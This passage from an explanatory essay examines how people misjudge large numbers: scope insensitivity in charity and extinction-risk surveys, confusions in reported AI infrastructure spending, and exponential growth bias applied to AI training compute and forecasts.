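A different explanation is diminishing sensitivity, which applies the formulas of Fechner and Stevens to lives. Prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, includes a similar curve for gains and losses. Suppose the perceived badness of a death toll is its square root, as in Stevens's formula with an exponent of 0.5. Reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 then lowers the badness by 13.1, while reducing them from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it by 1.6. Both reductions save 1,000 people, but the first seems worth about eight times as much.

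Diminishing sensitivity alone cannot easily explain the bird study. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's judgments of war death tolls followed an exponent of 0.32, so a toll a hundred times as large seemed only 4.4 times as large. If payments for birds had followed the same exponent, they would have risen from $80 to about $350. The exponent also changed with the way the tolls were presented, rising to 0.99, or almost exactly proportionate, when the same tolls appeared as deaths per day instead of deaths per war.

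Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that sensitivity to deaths may diminish because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know of, and most deadly events kill few people. An event that kills 50 people ranks well above one that kills 5, because many of the events that come to mind fall between them. But almost every event people remember killed fewer than 100,000, so one that kills 200,000 hardly ranks higher than one that kills 100,000. If this is right, people in countries with different histories of disaster should react differently to the same toll. A toll in the billions would be far larger than any that people could compare it with.

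People may also be unable to evaluate a number that they see alone. In an experiment by Hsee, people offered more for a secondhand dictionary that looked new than for one with more entries and a torn cover when each person saw only one of them. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Few people know how many entries a dictionary should have. Respondents in the bird study may have had the same difficulty, since each saw only one number and few people know how many dead ducks are a lot.

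Hsee's related finding that people sometimes prefer the smaller option when they see each option alone has held up well. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, presented at a 2025 conference, reports a replication with 403 people. The effect appeared in all three experiments, with sizes of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

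Finally, people may have a fixed budget for good causes. Someone who can spare $25 for wildlife this year will offer $25 for any number of birds. Researchers then learn that person's budget but almost nothing about how much they value the birds. This could explain why the median was $25 in all three groups, though $25 is also a convenient round number.

### Asking about one victim first

If people can't evaluate a number alone, giving them something to compare it with should help. In 2013, Hsee and colleagues proposed a technique called unit asking, in which people first say how much they would give to help one person and then how much they would give to help the whole group.

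In two replications on the research blog Data Colada, the technique again raised donations, but by less than in the original experiment (0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88). The technique was meant to solve a problem seen in the original experiment, where people had offered roughly as much for one child as for 20, about $15 and $18. In both replications, however, people gave significantly more for 20.

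In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) tested whether donations would grow with the size of the group. They used unit asking, which asks about one person before asking about the whole group, and a longer version, which asks about larger and larger groups until it reaches the total. In four studies with 2,045 people, they found no evidence that people offered more for larger groups with either technique. Asking about one person first increased donations, and the longer version increased them further in three of the four studies. This is useful to fundraisers, but an increase of the same size for every group doesn't make donations more sensitive to group size.

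A fifth study, with 537 people, used a contingent valuation design instead of asking for donations. This time people offered more for larger groups with every technique. The contrast fits the idea that a charitable budget limits donations, and it supports the economists' view that the design of the question matters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between separate studies.

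### When the same answer is reasonable

Suppose a charity can save a child's life for $5,000. A gift of $50 covers a hundredth of that cost, whether the charity has a thousand children left to save or a million. Donors should care what their gift will achieve, so someone with $50 to spare has no reason to give $50,000 just because the problem is a thousand times as large.

A government choosing between two programs that cost the same has a strong reason to choose the one that saves a hundred times as many people. If people's answers about public programs stay flat as the number saved grows, that is therefore better evidence of a mistake than if their donations stay flat.

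Feelings can also only get so strong, so nobody can be a thousand times as upset about a million deaths as about a thousand, and it would do no good if they could. Someone who feels the same about both can still calculate the difference, and vote or set priorities accordingly.

### Is losing everyone much worse than losing nearly everyone?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would also end humanity's future.

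Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on British and American adults and on students at Oxford. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. The researchers asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. They described those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

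| What participants considered | British adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Death of 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility of 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% | – |
| Deaths of people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Deaths of people, with a very long and happy future for humanity if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

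Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Scenarios involving zebras and sterility, which were meant to draw attention away from the victims, led more people to find extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterility was not statistically reliable in the US. Mentioning the future also had an effect, and promising a wonderful future had the largest. The promise made little difference to people who regard preventing such catastrophes as their most important cause. Among them, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without it and 95% with it, but this group gave only 65 answers in all.

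Most people said that the first difference is greater, which is correct if only deaths count. With a population of eight billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. The results therefore aren't evidence of scope insensitivity, though they can look like it. If people made a mistake, it was leaving out those who would otherwise live later, and that is a mistake only if the loss of future lives matters morally. Philosophers disagree about how much it does. In another of the studies, Americans were close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

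The version with the happy future is also a somewhat loaded test, because participants are told that humanity will recover from the 80% catastrophe and then live without war, crime or sadness. Nobody could be sure of that in a real catastrophe. Still, the experiment shows that people's judgments depend on what they assume about the future, so a bare statement that AI might "kill everyone" leaves readers to supply their own assumptions.

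How highly people rank extinction risk also depends on what they compare it with. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different American sample ranked reducing the risk among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Seeing the alternatives helped students count lives in the charity experiment, but here it seems to have made a very large stake less prominent.

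Coleman and colleagues also adapted unit asking to extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million people. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who required a 40% chance for the city would, counting expected deaths alone, require only 0.005% for the world. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for the world only from 20% to 9.5%. It did not reliably change how people divided resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

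In a further experiment with 568 people, Coleman and colleagues taught one group to use expected value, with examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands. The survey then mentioned several possible causes of extinction, including advanced AI, nuclear war, an asteroid and an engineered pandemic. The training didn't change how likely extinction had to be before people would put preventing it first, or the priority they gave it. But trained participants thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12% in the other group, so more of them concluded that it was not likely enough to come first.

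## What goes wrong when people judge AI spending?

A reader can know exactly how a billion compares with a trillion and still misjudge AI spending, because the term "AI spending" covers several different things. In late 2026 it could mean money that companies had already spent, budgets for the rest of the year, contracts running for decades, or an economist's projection to 2032. Share values, which are not spending, often appeared alongside these figures.

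| Amount | Who it covers | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $720–740 billion | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 2026 | Companies' forecasts of their capital expenditure |
| Over $800 billion | The same four and Oracle | 2026 | Projection of capital expenditure |
| Over $3 trillion | The same five | Many years | Contracts to buy, build and lease |
| $10.3 trillion | AI infrastructure in the US | 2025–2032 | An economist's projection |
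| $81 billion | Anthropic | November 2026 | Cash from selling shares |
| $1.75 trillion | Anthropic | One day's closing price | Market value of all its shares |

### Budgets, contracts and share values

The $720 billion to $740 billion total adds up the four companies' guidance, the forecasts they give investors. Fitzgerald lists $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft. The four had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so nearly 30% of the total was still a forecast. In January, the forecasts had totaled about $640 billion.

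Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but only $51.1 billion of that went to AWS, its cloud computing business. The rest of Amazon includes a huge network of warehouses. Yet Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, describes the four companies' whole $720 billion as money for AI infrastructure.

The figure that includes Oracle has been misquoted in the same way. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution conference paper, the finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed $800 billion in 2026. *Data Centers* (Collyns 2026) cites the paper for $800 billion of spending on data centers, although the projection covers capital expenditure of every kind.

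The $3 trillion consists of spending commitments. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta accounts for over $800 billion, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet told investors that it had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, mostly or partly leases that had not yet begun. Together these equal more than five years of Google's capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, but some of the contracts are for energy, which is a running cost rather than capital expenditure.

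Anthropic's market value is even further from spending. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which comes to about $81 billion. These were only about 5% of its shares. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, so Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The price rose 17% on the first day, which brought its market value to roughly $1.75 trillion. That day's trading added some $250 billion, three times what the offering raised, but gave the company no more money to spend.

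### From one campus to $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection starts with the cost of a single AI campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average US households use. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. A gigawatt is five times 200 megawatts, so a 1-gigawatt campus costs

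5 × ($2.2 billion + $0.4 billion + $5.6 billion) = $41 billion

Some people leave out the equipment when they give the cost of a data center. The price given for Meta's Hyperion project is about $30 billion for roughly 2 gigawatts, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the building and power infrastructure alone cost $13 billion per gigawatt, so the Hyperion price probably covers few of the chips, if any.

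The paper projects that developers will complete 183 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032. At $41 billion each, those gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion. Developers will complete another 118 gigawatts after 2032, and early spending on these projects presumably accounts for most of the remaining $2.8 trillion. Dividing the total by eight years gives

$10.3 trillion / 8 ≈ $1.29 trillion a year

which is 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, if GDP averages about $35.5 trillion over the period.

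The number of gigawatts is the least certain input. In the paper's model, another 227 gigawatts are never completed, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Pricing all 527 gigawatts at $41 billion each would give $21.6 trillion, so the total depends heavily on how many projects fail. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft used the same cost per gigawatt but a simpler assumption of 200 gigawatts, which gave $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP, and the total grew by a quarter over the next six months.

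Other forecasters expect much less. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, added to the 57 gigawatts already in place, would give the US 240 gigawatts by 2032. Collyns cites the International Energy Agency's baseline of 226 gigawatts for the entire world in 2030. The agency's other scenarios range from 158 to 305.

### Is the buildout larger than the railroads?

A dollar bought far more during the railroad building of the 1880s than it does today, and the economy was much smaller. Van Nieuwerburgh adjusts for both differences by dividing spending by GDP, and concludes that the projected AI buildout would be larger, relative to the economy, than the booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications.

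The estimates for the past also changed between the two drafts. The September figures below for railroads and telecommunications come from EconoTimes, and the one for highways comes from a Reuters report, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026).

| Boom | Yearly average, March draft | Yearly average, September draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 | 2.8% of GDP | 3.63% |
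| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | A bit more than 1% |
| Telecommunications, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |

In March, the AI projection was about a sixth higher than the railroad estimate. By September it was more than 60% higher, mainly because the AI projection had grown. The estimate for the telecommunications boom also rose by over a third, even though that boom ended more than two decades ago, so the historical figures are clearly rough. Van Nieuwerburgh said in an October interview that the calculations for past booms used different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and other rolling stock.

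Leaving the trains out of the railroad figure could matter a great deal. About two-thirds of the AI figure is for the equipment inside the buildings, and without it AI spending would fall to about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure. Adding the trains to the railroads would be fairer than taking the chips out of the data centers. The AI figure might still be larger, but the ranking depends on what the researcher counts.

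A share of GDP also leaves out how long the assets last, so two booms with the same share can leave very different amounts behind. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40. Much of the equipment that companies buy in 2026 will therefore need replacing by about 2032, whereas a railroad embankment can last for generations.

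Other denominators are useful for other questions. Collyns puts the five companies' $800 billion at about 9% of all US capital expenditure. This suggests how much of the country's investment depends on a few firms, but it overstates the share because the companies also build abroad. Comparing the spending with the companies' own income shows whether they can afford the buildout. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026 their capital expenditure will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

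For investors, the most useful comparison may be with revenue. Brown (2026) reports in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, or roughly 9% of GDP, to earn a 10% return. Schneider adds that OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year. The 3.63% figure doesn't reflect either amount, and would be the same whether the data centers were very profitable or unused.

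### How a projection becomes a fact

News coverage of the September paper shows how quickly people can drop the conditions from a projection. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the projected buildout "would be larger" than the earlier booms. On September 24, the Wall Street Journal called AI "on track to become" the country's biggest economic bet (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*). Schneider also began with "on track", but then wrote that the expansion "will consume" about 3.6% of GDP a year. In Brown's article, Van Nieuwerburgh himself used the present tense, calling the buildout "by far the largest".

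The next day, Talking Points Memo's *The AI Economy* (2026) described AI as "already" the biggest infrastructure build in American history. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) gives this some support, putting data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, above the September estimate of 2.24% for the railroads. But the 2.5% is AI's peak so far, compared with a two-decade average for the railroads, and it includes computers that companies would have bought without an AI boom.

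Most of the $10.3 trillion has not been spent yet. At Furman's 2.5% of GDP, or about $840 billion a year, eight years of spending would total $6.7 trillion. To reach $10.3 trillion, companies would have to average $1.29 trillion a year, which means spending much more in later years than they do now. Readers who take the projection for a fact won't notice that it assumes this growth.

The railroad comparison changed in retelling too. A Columbia Business School article described the March estimate of 2.8% as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak". The March draft compared it with the railroads' average over 25 years, which must have been lower than the peak.

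### Why spending of 2.5% of GDP has raised GDP by 0.3%

Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimates that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, while another economist projects that the buildout will average 3.63% of GDP. The two figures measure different things, and you can get from one to the other in a few steps. Readers who don't know this may think that one of the economists is off by an order of magnitude.

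| What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh's projected yearly average, 2025–2032 | 3.63% |
| Furman's figure for current spending | About 2.5% |
| The part above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| The part of that which US producers supply | About 0.3% |

The first step replaces a projection with current spending. The second subtracts what companies would probably have spent anyway, since they were already buying computers before the boom. For the third, Furman assumes that 75% of the additional spending goes to imports, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment, and only about 10% for construction.

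Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million and so do imports. The two cancel, and US GDP stays the same. Of the 1.3% of GDP in additional spending, only a quarter therefore adds to GDP directly:

1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

Furman's own estimate comes from FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the US economy that the Federal Reserve uses. The model also accounts for indirect effects, such as higher interest rates that slow housing construction, but the result is again about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom doubles the effect to about 0.6%, because people spend more when their shares are worth more.

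Furman warns that this is just one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, so neither 0.3% nor 3.63% measures AI's total effect on the economy. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is more useful for judging the risk of bad loans, because investors have to finance imported chips as well as domestic buildings. Furman's is the better guide to jobs and output. In the model, if the data center boom and the gains in AI shares both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not be a recession.

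A third way of using GDP, comparing the increase in AI investment with GDP growth, gives the most dramatic result. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft attributes essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure. Growth is tiny compared with GDP itself. If the economy grows by 0.2% in a quarter and AI investment increases by 0.2% of GDP, the increase in investment equals "all" the growth, even if most of the money goes to foreign suppliers.

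### Mistakes in adding and comparing

People easily confuse totals with yearly rates. The accounting firm PwC projects $31.6 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2050 (Revell, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050*). That total is about three times Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion, but it covers a much longer period. Over 25 years, it comes to about $1.26 trillion a year, slightly less than Van Nieuwerburgh's $1.29 trillion. Just under half of PwC's total is for the US, so PwC expects about half as much US spending per year as Van Nieuwerburgh does.

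People make the same mistake when they divide a multi-year total by one year's GDP. The $10.3 trillion is about 31% of current US GDP, but it covers eight years of spending and should be compared with eight years of GDP. Similar numbers can also mislead when they measure different things. Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.7 trillion is the revenue that the infrastructure would need in 2032 alone. The research firm Gartner expects US AI data centers to earn less than $3.6 trillion in total by 2030, when they would need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, according to 第一财经's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026). A reader who sees only the $3.7 trillion and the $3.6 trillion might conclude that the industry is nearly on target.

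Double counting is a particular risk with AI because the companies fund each other. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a cloud company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The investment and the order each make headlines as $10 billion deals. A reader who adds them gets $20 billion, but the cloud company has bought only $10 billion worth of chips, and the chipmaker has in effect paid for its shares with chips.

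Such arrangements are common. 第一财经 cites research by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, on US companies in the AI supply chain. In the study's sample from 2021 to 2025, 55.2% of the money invested in these companies came from other companies in the chain. Anyone who adds up announced deals will therefore often count the same money more than once. The figure doesn't mean that 55% of AI spending is double counted, though, because buying a stake in a company is different from buying chips.

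Leases can also lead people to count the same spending more than once. In October, a group of financial firms announced $63 billion in financing for a new company that will buy chips and network equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The same equipment can appear as loans, as the new company's capital expenditure, as Broadcom's sales and as Anthropic's lease commitments. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start leasing the finished sites in 2028 and 2029. Adding construction costs to Meta's future rent would count the buildings twice. Even Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, does not know whether Meta will report its 20% as capital expenditure.

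Comparing spending across years requires adjusting for inflation. PwC expects yearly data center spending to reach $1.8 trillion in 2050. If that figure is in 2050 dollars and prices rise by 3% a year, it will buy what about $890 billion buys in 2026. That is not much more than five companies together expect to spend in 2026.

Finally, people can mistake pledges for money spent. Part of next year's capital expenditure will pay for equipment that companies have already promised to buy, so adding that expenditure to this year's commitments counts the equipment twice. Some pledges also depend on money that nobody has yet agreed to provide. The computing company Nscale signed long-term agreements with Anthropic worth up to about $44.6 billion. According to 第一财经, Nscale disclosed in September that it did not yet have binding commitments for the financing they required.

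### Is number bias part of the problem?

People who have no trouble with large numbers can make every one of these mistakes, but trouble with large numbers plausibly makes them worse. Someone who places billion and trillion as equal steps on a number line, as in the segmented linear pattern, may not notice that a sum of commitments is too large to be a yearly budget. This effect on judgments of AI spending is an inference, because none of the experiments on number lines and scope insensitivity covered AI budgets.

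Asking people to guess the budgets wouldn't show whether they misjudge large numbers or just don't know the figures, so a better test would state the figures and vary only their size. Researchers could ask one group which plan spends more per year, $15 trillion over 25 years or $10 trillion over eight, and ask another group the same question with $15 and $10. The correct answer is the plan with the smaller total both times. If both groups did equally badly, the cause would be that people ignore the period, but if only the first group did badly, the size of the numbers would be the cause.

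## Why is the growth of AI computing power hard to judge?

Most of the cost of an AI data center is for chips and other equipment, and the computing power this money buys has been multiplying from year to year. People tend to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it multiplies at a steady rate, which is called exponential growth bias.

A quantity that grows fourfold every year is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, times its starting size after ten years. It increases by three times its starting size in the first year, so someone who adds that same increase every year gets 1 + 3 × 10, or 31, times the starting size. The two calculations agree after one year, but after ten years the second is too low by a factor of more than 30,000.

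Psychologists and economists have studied this mistake using loans, coronavirus cases and invented statistics. No participant in the experiments described here had to project AI computing power, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

### Experiments on exponential growth bias

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), a follow-up paper, gives a typical series in which an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

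The answers in the 1975 study fitted a simple formula, which Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) describe in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the series is

y = e^(bx)

then each step multiplies it by e^b. People continued the series as if each step multiplied it by

α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. In the example, b is 1. A person with α at 1 and β at 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year and predicts about 400 for 1980. With α at 1.1, the prediction is about 650. Someone who just keeps adding the last increase, 93 a year, gets 613. This is why researchers often describe the bias as treating exponential growth as if it were linear.

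In the 1978 paper's experiments, seeing more of the series did not improve people's predictions. People did much better with series that shrink. If the index falls from 22,026 to 403 over five years, the best prediction for five years later is 3. Subtracting the last decrease from 403 would give a negative number after just one year, so a straight-line prediction is obviously wrong. It may therefore be easier to judge a claim that the cost of an AI task falls by three-quarters a year than a claim that computing power grows fourfold a year.

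The 1975 experiment has become a standard citation. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents it as flawed research that scientists increasingly cited to explain the pandemic, but the case for the bias no longer depends on that experiment.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys in which Americans estimated what they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 months, and what interest rate this implied. If someone expects to pay $100 a month, or $1,200 in total, the true annual rate is about 35%. It is higher than 20% because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month. People generally gave rates that were too low, and those with the largest errors tended to borrow more and save less. This correlation does not prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

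*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They evidently knew that the outbreak was large, but thought cases had risen by nearly the same number each day.

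In the second study, one group first read three sentences. These warned that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day and wrongly assume a steady pace, and added that US cases kept doubling every three days. This group's guesses curved upward more than the other group's but still fell short of the true numbers, and this group was more supportive of social distancing. The other group was not told how fast cases were doubling, so the improvement may have come from knowing the doubling rate as much as from the warning.

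The third study is better evidence because everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half the participants directly estimated the number of cases in 15 days. The others first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher. Breaking the problem into steps therefore helped people use information that both groups had.

Experience does not seem to reliably correct people's misjudgment of exponential growth. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar ran a worldwide online experiment and found more bias in countries where the outbreak was further along. Showing people past case counts as numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Lammers and colleagues cite evidence that the people who know least about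 exponential growth are especially sure of their forecasts. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic, and the amount people would pay had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers.

### How fast is computing power growing?

"AI computing power" can mean several quantities, which grow at different rates. The table uses the rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The ten-year figures only illustrate how much each quantity would grow if its rate lasted.

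| What is growing | Factor per year | Correct factor after ten years | Factor from adding the first year's increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49 | 54 | 5.9 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9,500 | 16 |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 9.8 million | 41 |

The same mistake produces a much larger error when growth is faster. It underestimates the first factor by about nine times and the last by about 240,000 times. Readers who know from experience how quickly computers get cheaper will still have poor intuitions about training compute, which also grows because companies use more chips and run them for longer.

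The true growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to six each year. Those rates sound similar, but over ten years, fourfold growth produces about a millionfold increase and sixfold growth about a 60-millionfold increase. A ten-year projection can therefore be wrong by more than an order of magnitude even if the arithmetic is correct.

### The gap between 10^25 and 10^26

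Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to Tech Jack Solutions, while California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses 10^26. California's threshold is ten times as high, but it looks only 4% higher to a reader who treats the exponents as ordinary quantities. A company could train nine models with 1.1 × 10^25 operations each, all above the European threshold, and still use fewer than 10^26 operations in total.

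At fivefold growth a year, the time needed to grow tenfold is

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years

or about 17 months. With growth of four to six times a year, it is between 15 and 20 months. A linear thinker who starts at 10^25 and adds 4 × 10^25 every year reaches 10^26 in 27 months, which is not a terrible estimate. The next tenfold increase, to 10^27, takes another 17 months at the true rate, but the linear thinker expects it to take more than 22 years. A person can therefore do reasonably well on short forecasts and still be hopelessly wrong about longer ones.

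These calculations describe the largest training runs. Many important models use much less computing power, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the models below that level included some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude required. The figure covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10^26 operations, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

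The disclosure also matters for Epoch AI's trend because companies usually keep their training compute secret. Outsiders have to estimate it, and errors in their estimates can change the apparent growth rate. By Epoch AI's count, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Given the disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a fifth as much.

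McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. Anthropic proposed a lower threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish said might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

### Why doesn't ten times the compute give ten times the capability?

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year. Suppose a certain ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. It would take 10^25 operations in about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or in about 15 months if it improves sixfold. A model with all the abilities that worried California lawmakers could then fall below even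 the European threshold.

Genewein and colleagues combine better hardware, growing investment and better algorithms into a single measure, "effective compute", by multiplying their growth rates:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of more than 10 times a year. Someone who adds them instead gets 7, and someone who looks only at the hardware gets 1.5. People can thus underestimate growth even before they project it forward.

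The other reason is that models learn in more than one way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and developers measure its errors with a number called the loss. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it learns tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies set common limits based partly on loss.

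*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) includes some of Kaplan's examples, with each model's score on an index of capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model, with a loss of about 0.876 compared with 0.902, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Loss isn't the same as compute, but these examples show that a model can become much more capable without any improvement in loss, which is what pretraining directly reduces.

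Capability need not grow in proportion to total compute. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by a roughly constant 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute kept multiplying. If each fivefold increase in compute is followed by the same gain in points, it is right to think of the index as growing linearly rather than exponentially. But a one-point gain may take a model from useless to useful at a job, or make no practical difference, so readers can't judge from the 14 points or the factor of five how much more an AI system can do.

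### Did forecasters underestimate AI because of the bias?

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four questions about AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

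In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reached much the same conclusion about the following period. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

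The forecasting record gives several reasons to doubt that a failure to understand exponential growth is the main cause of forecasters' errors. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may be another example of humanity's inability to understand such growth, but it doesn't test this.

Eighteen months is too short for linear extrapolation to explain why something given a 2% chance happened. A quantity that grows fivefold a year grows by a factor of 11 in that time, while adding at the first year's pace gives a factor of 7. The stronger bias in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment would cause larger errors, but their participants extrapolated by intuition, while superforecasters can use a calculator.

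The pace also changed when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's index had been rising by 6 points a year, and it then rose by 14. Someone who extended the old trend perfectly would have expected a gain of 12 points over two years, but the actual gain was 28. Todd also meant his numbers to show what a "continuation of trend" would imply, and they were too low.

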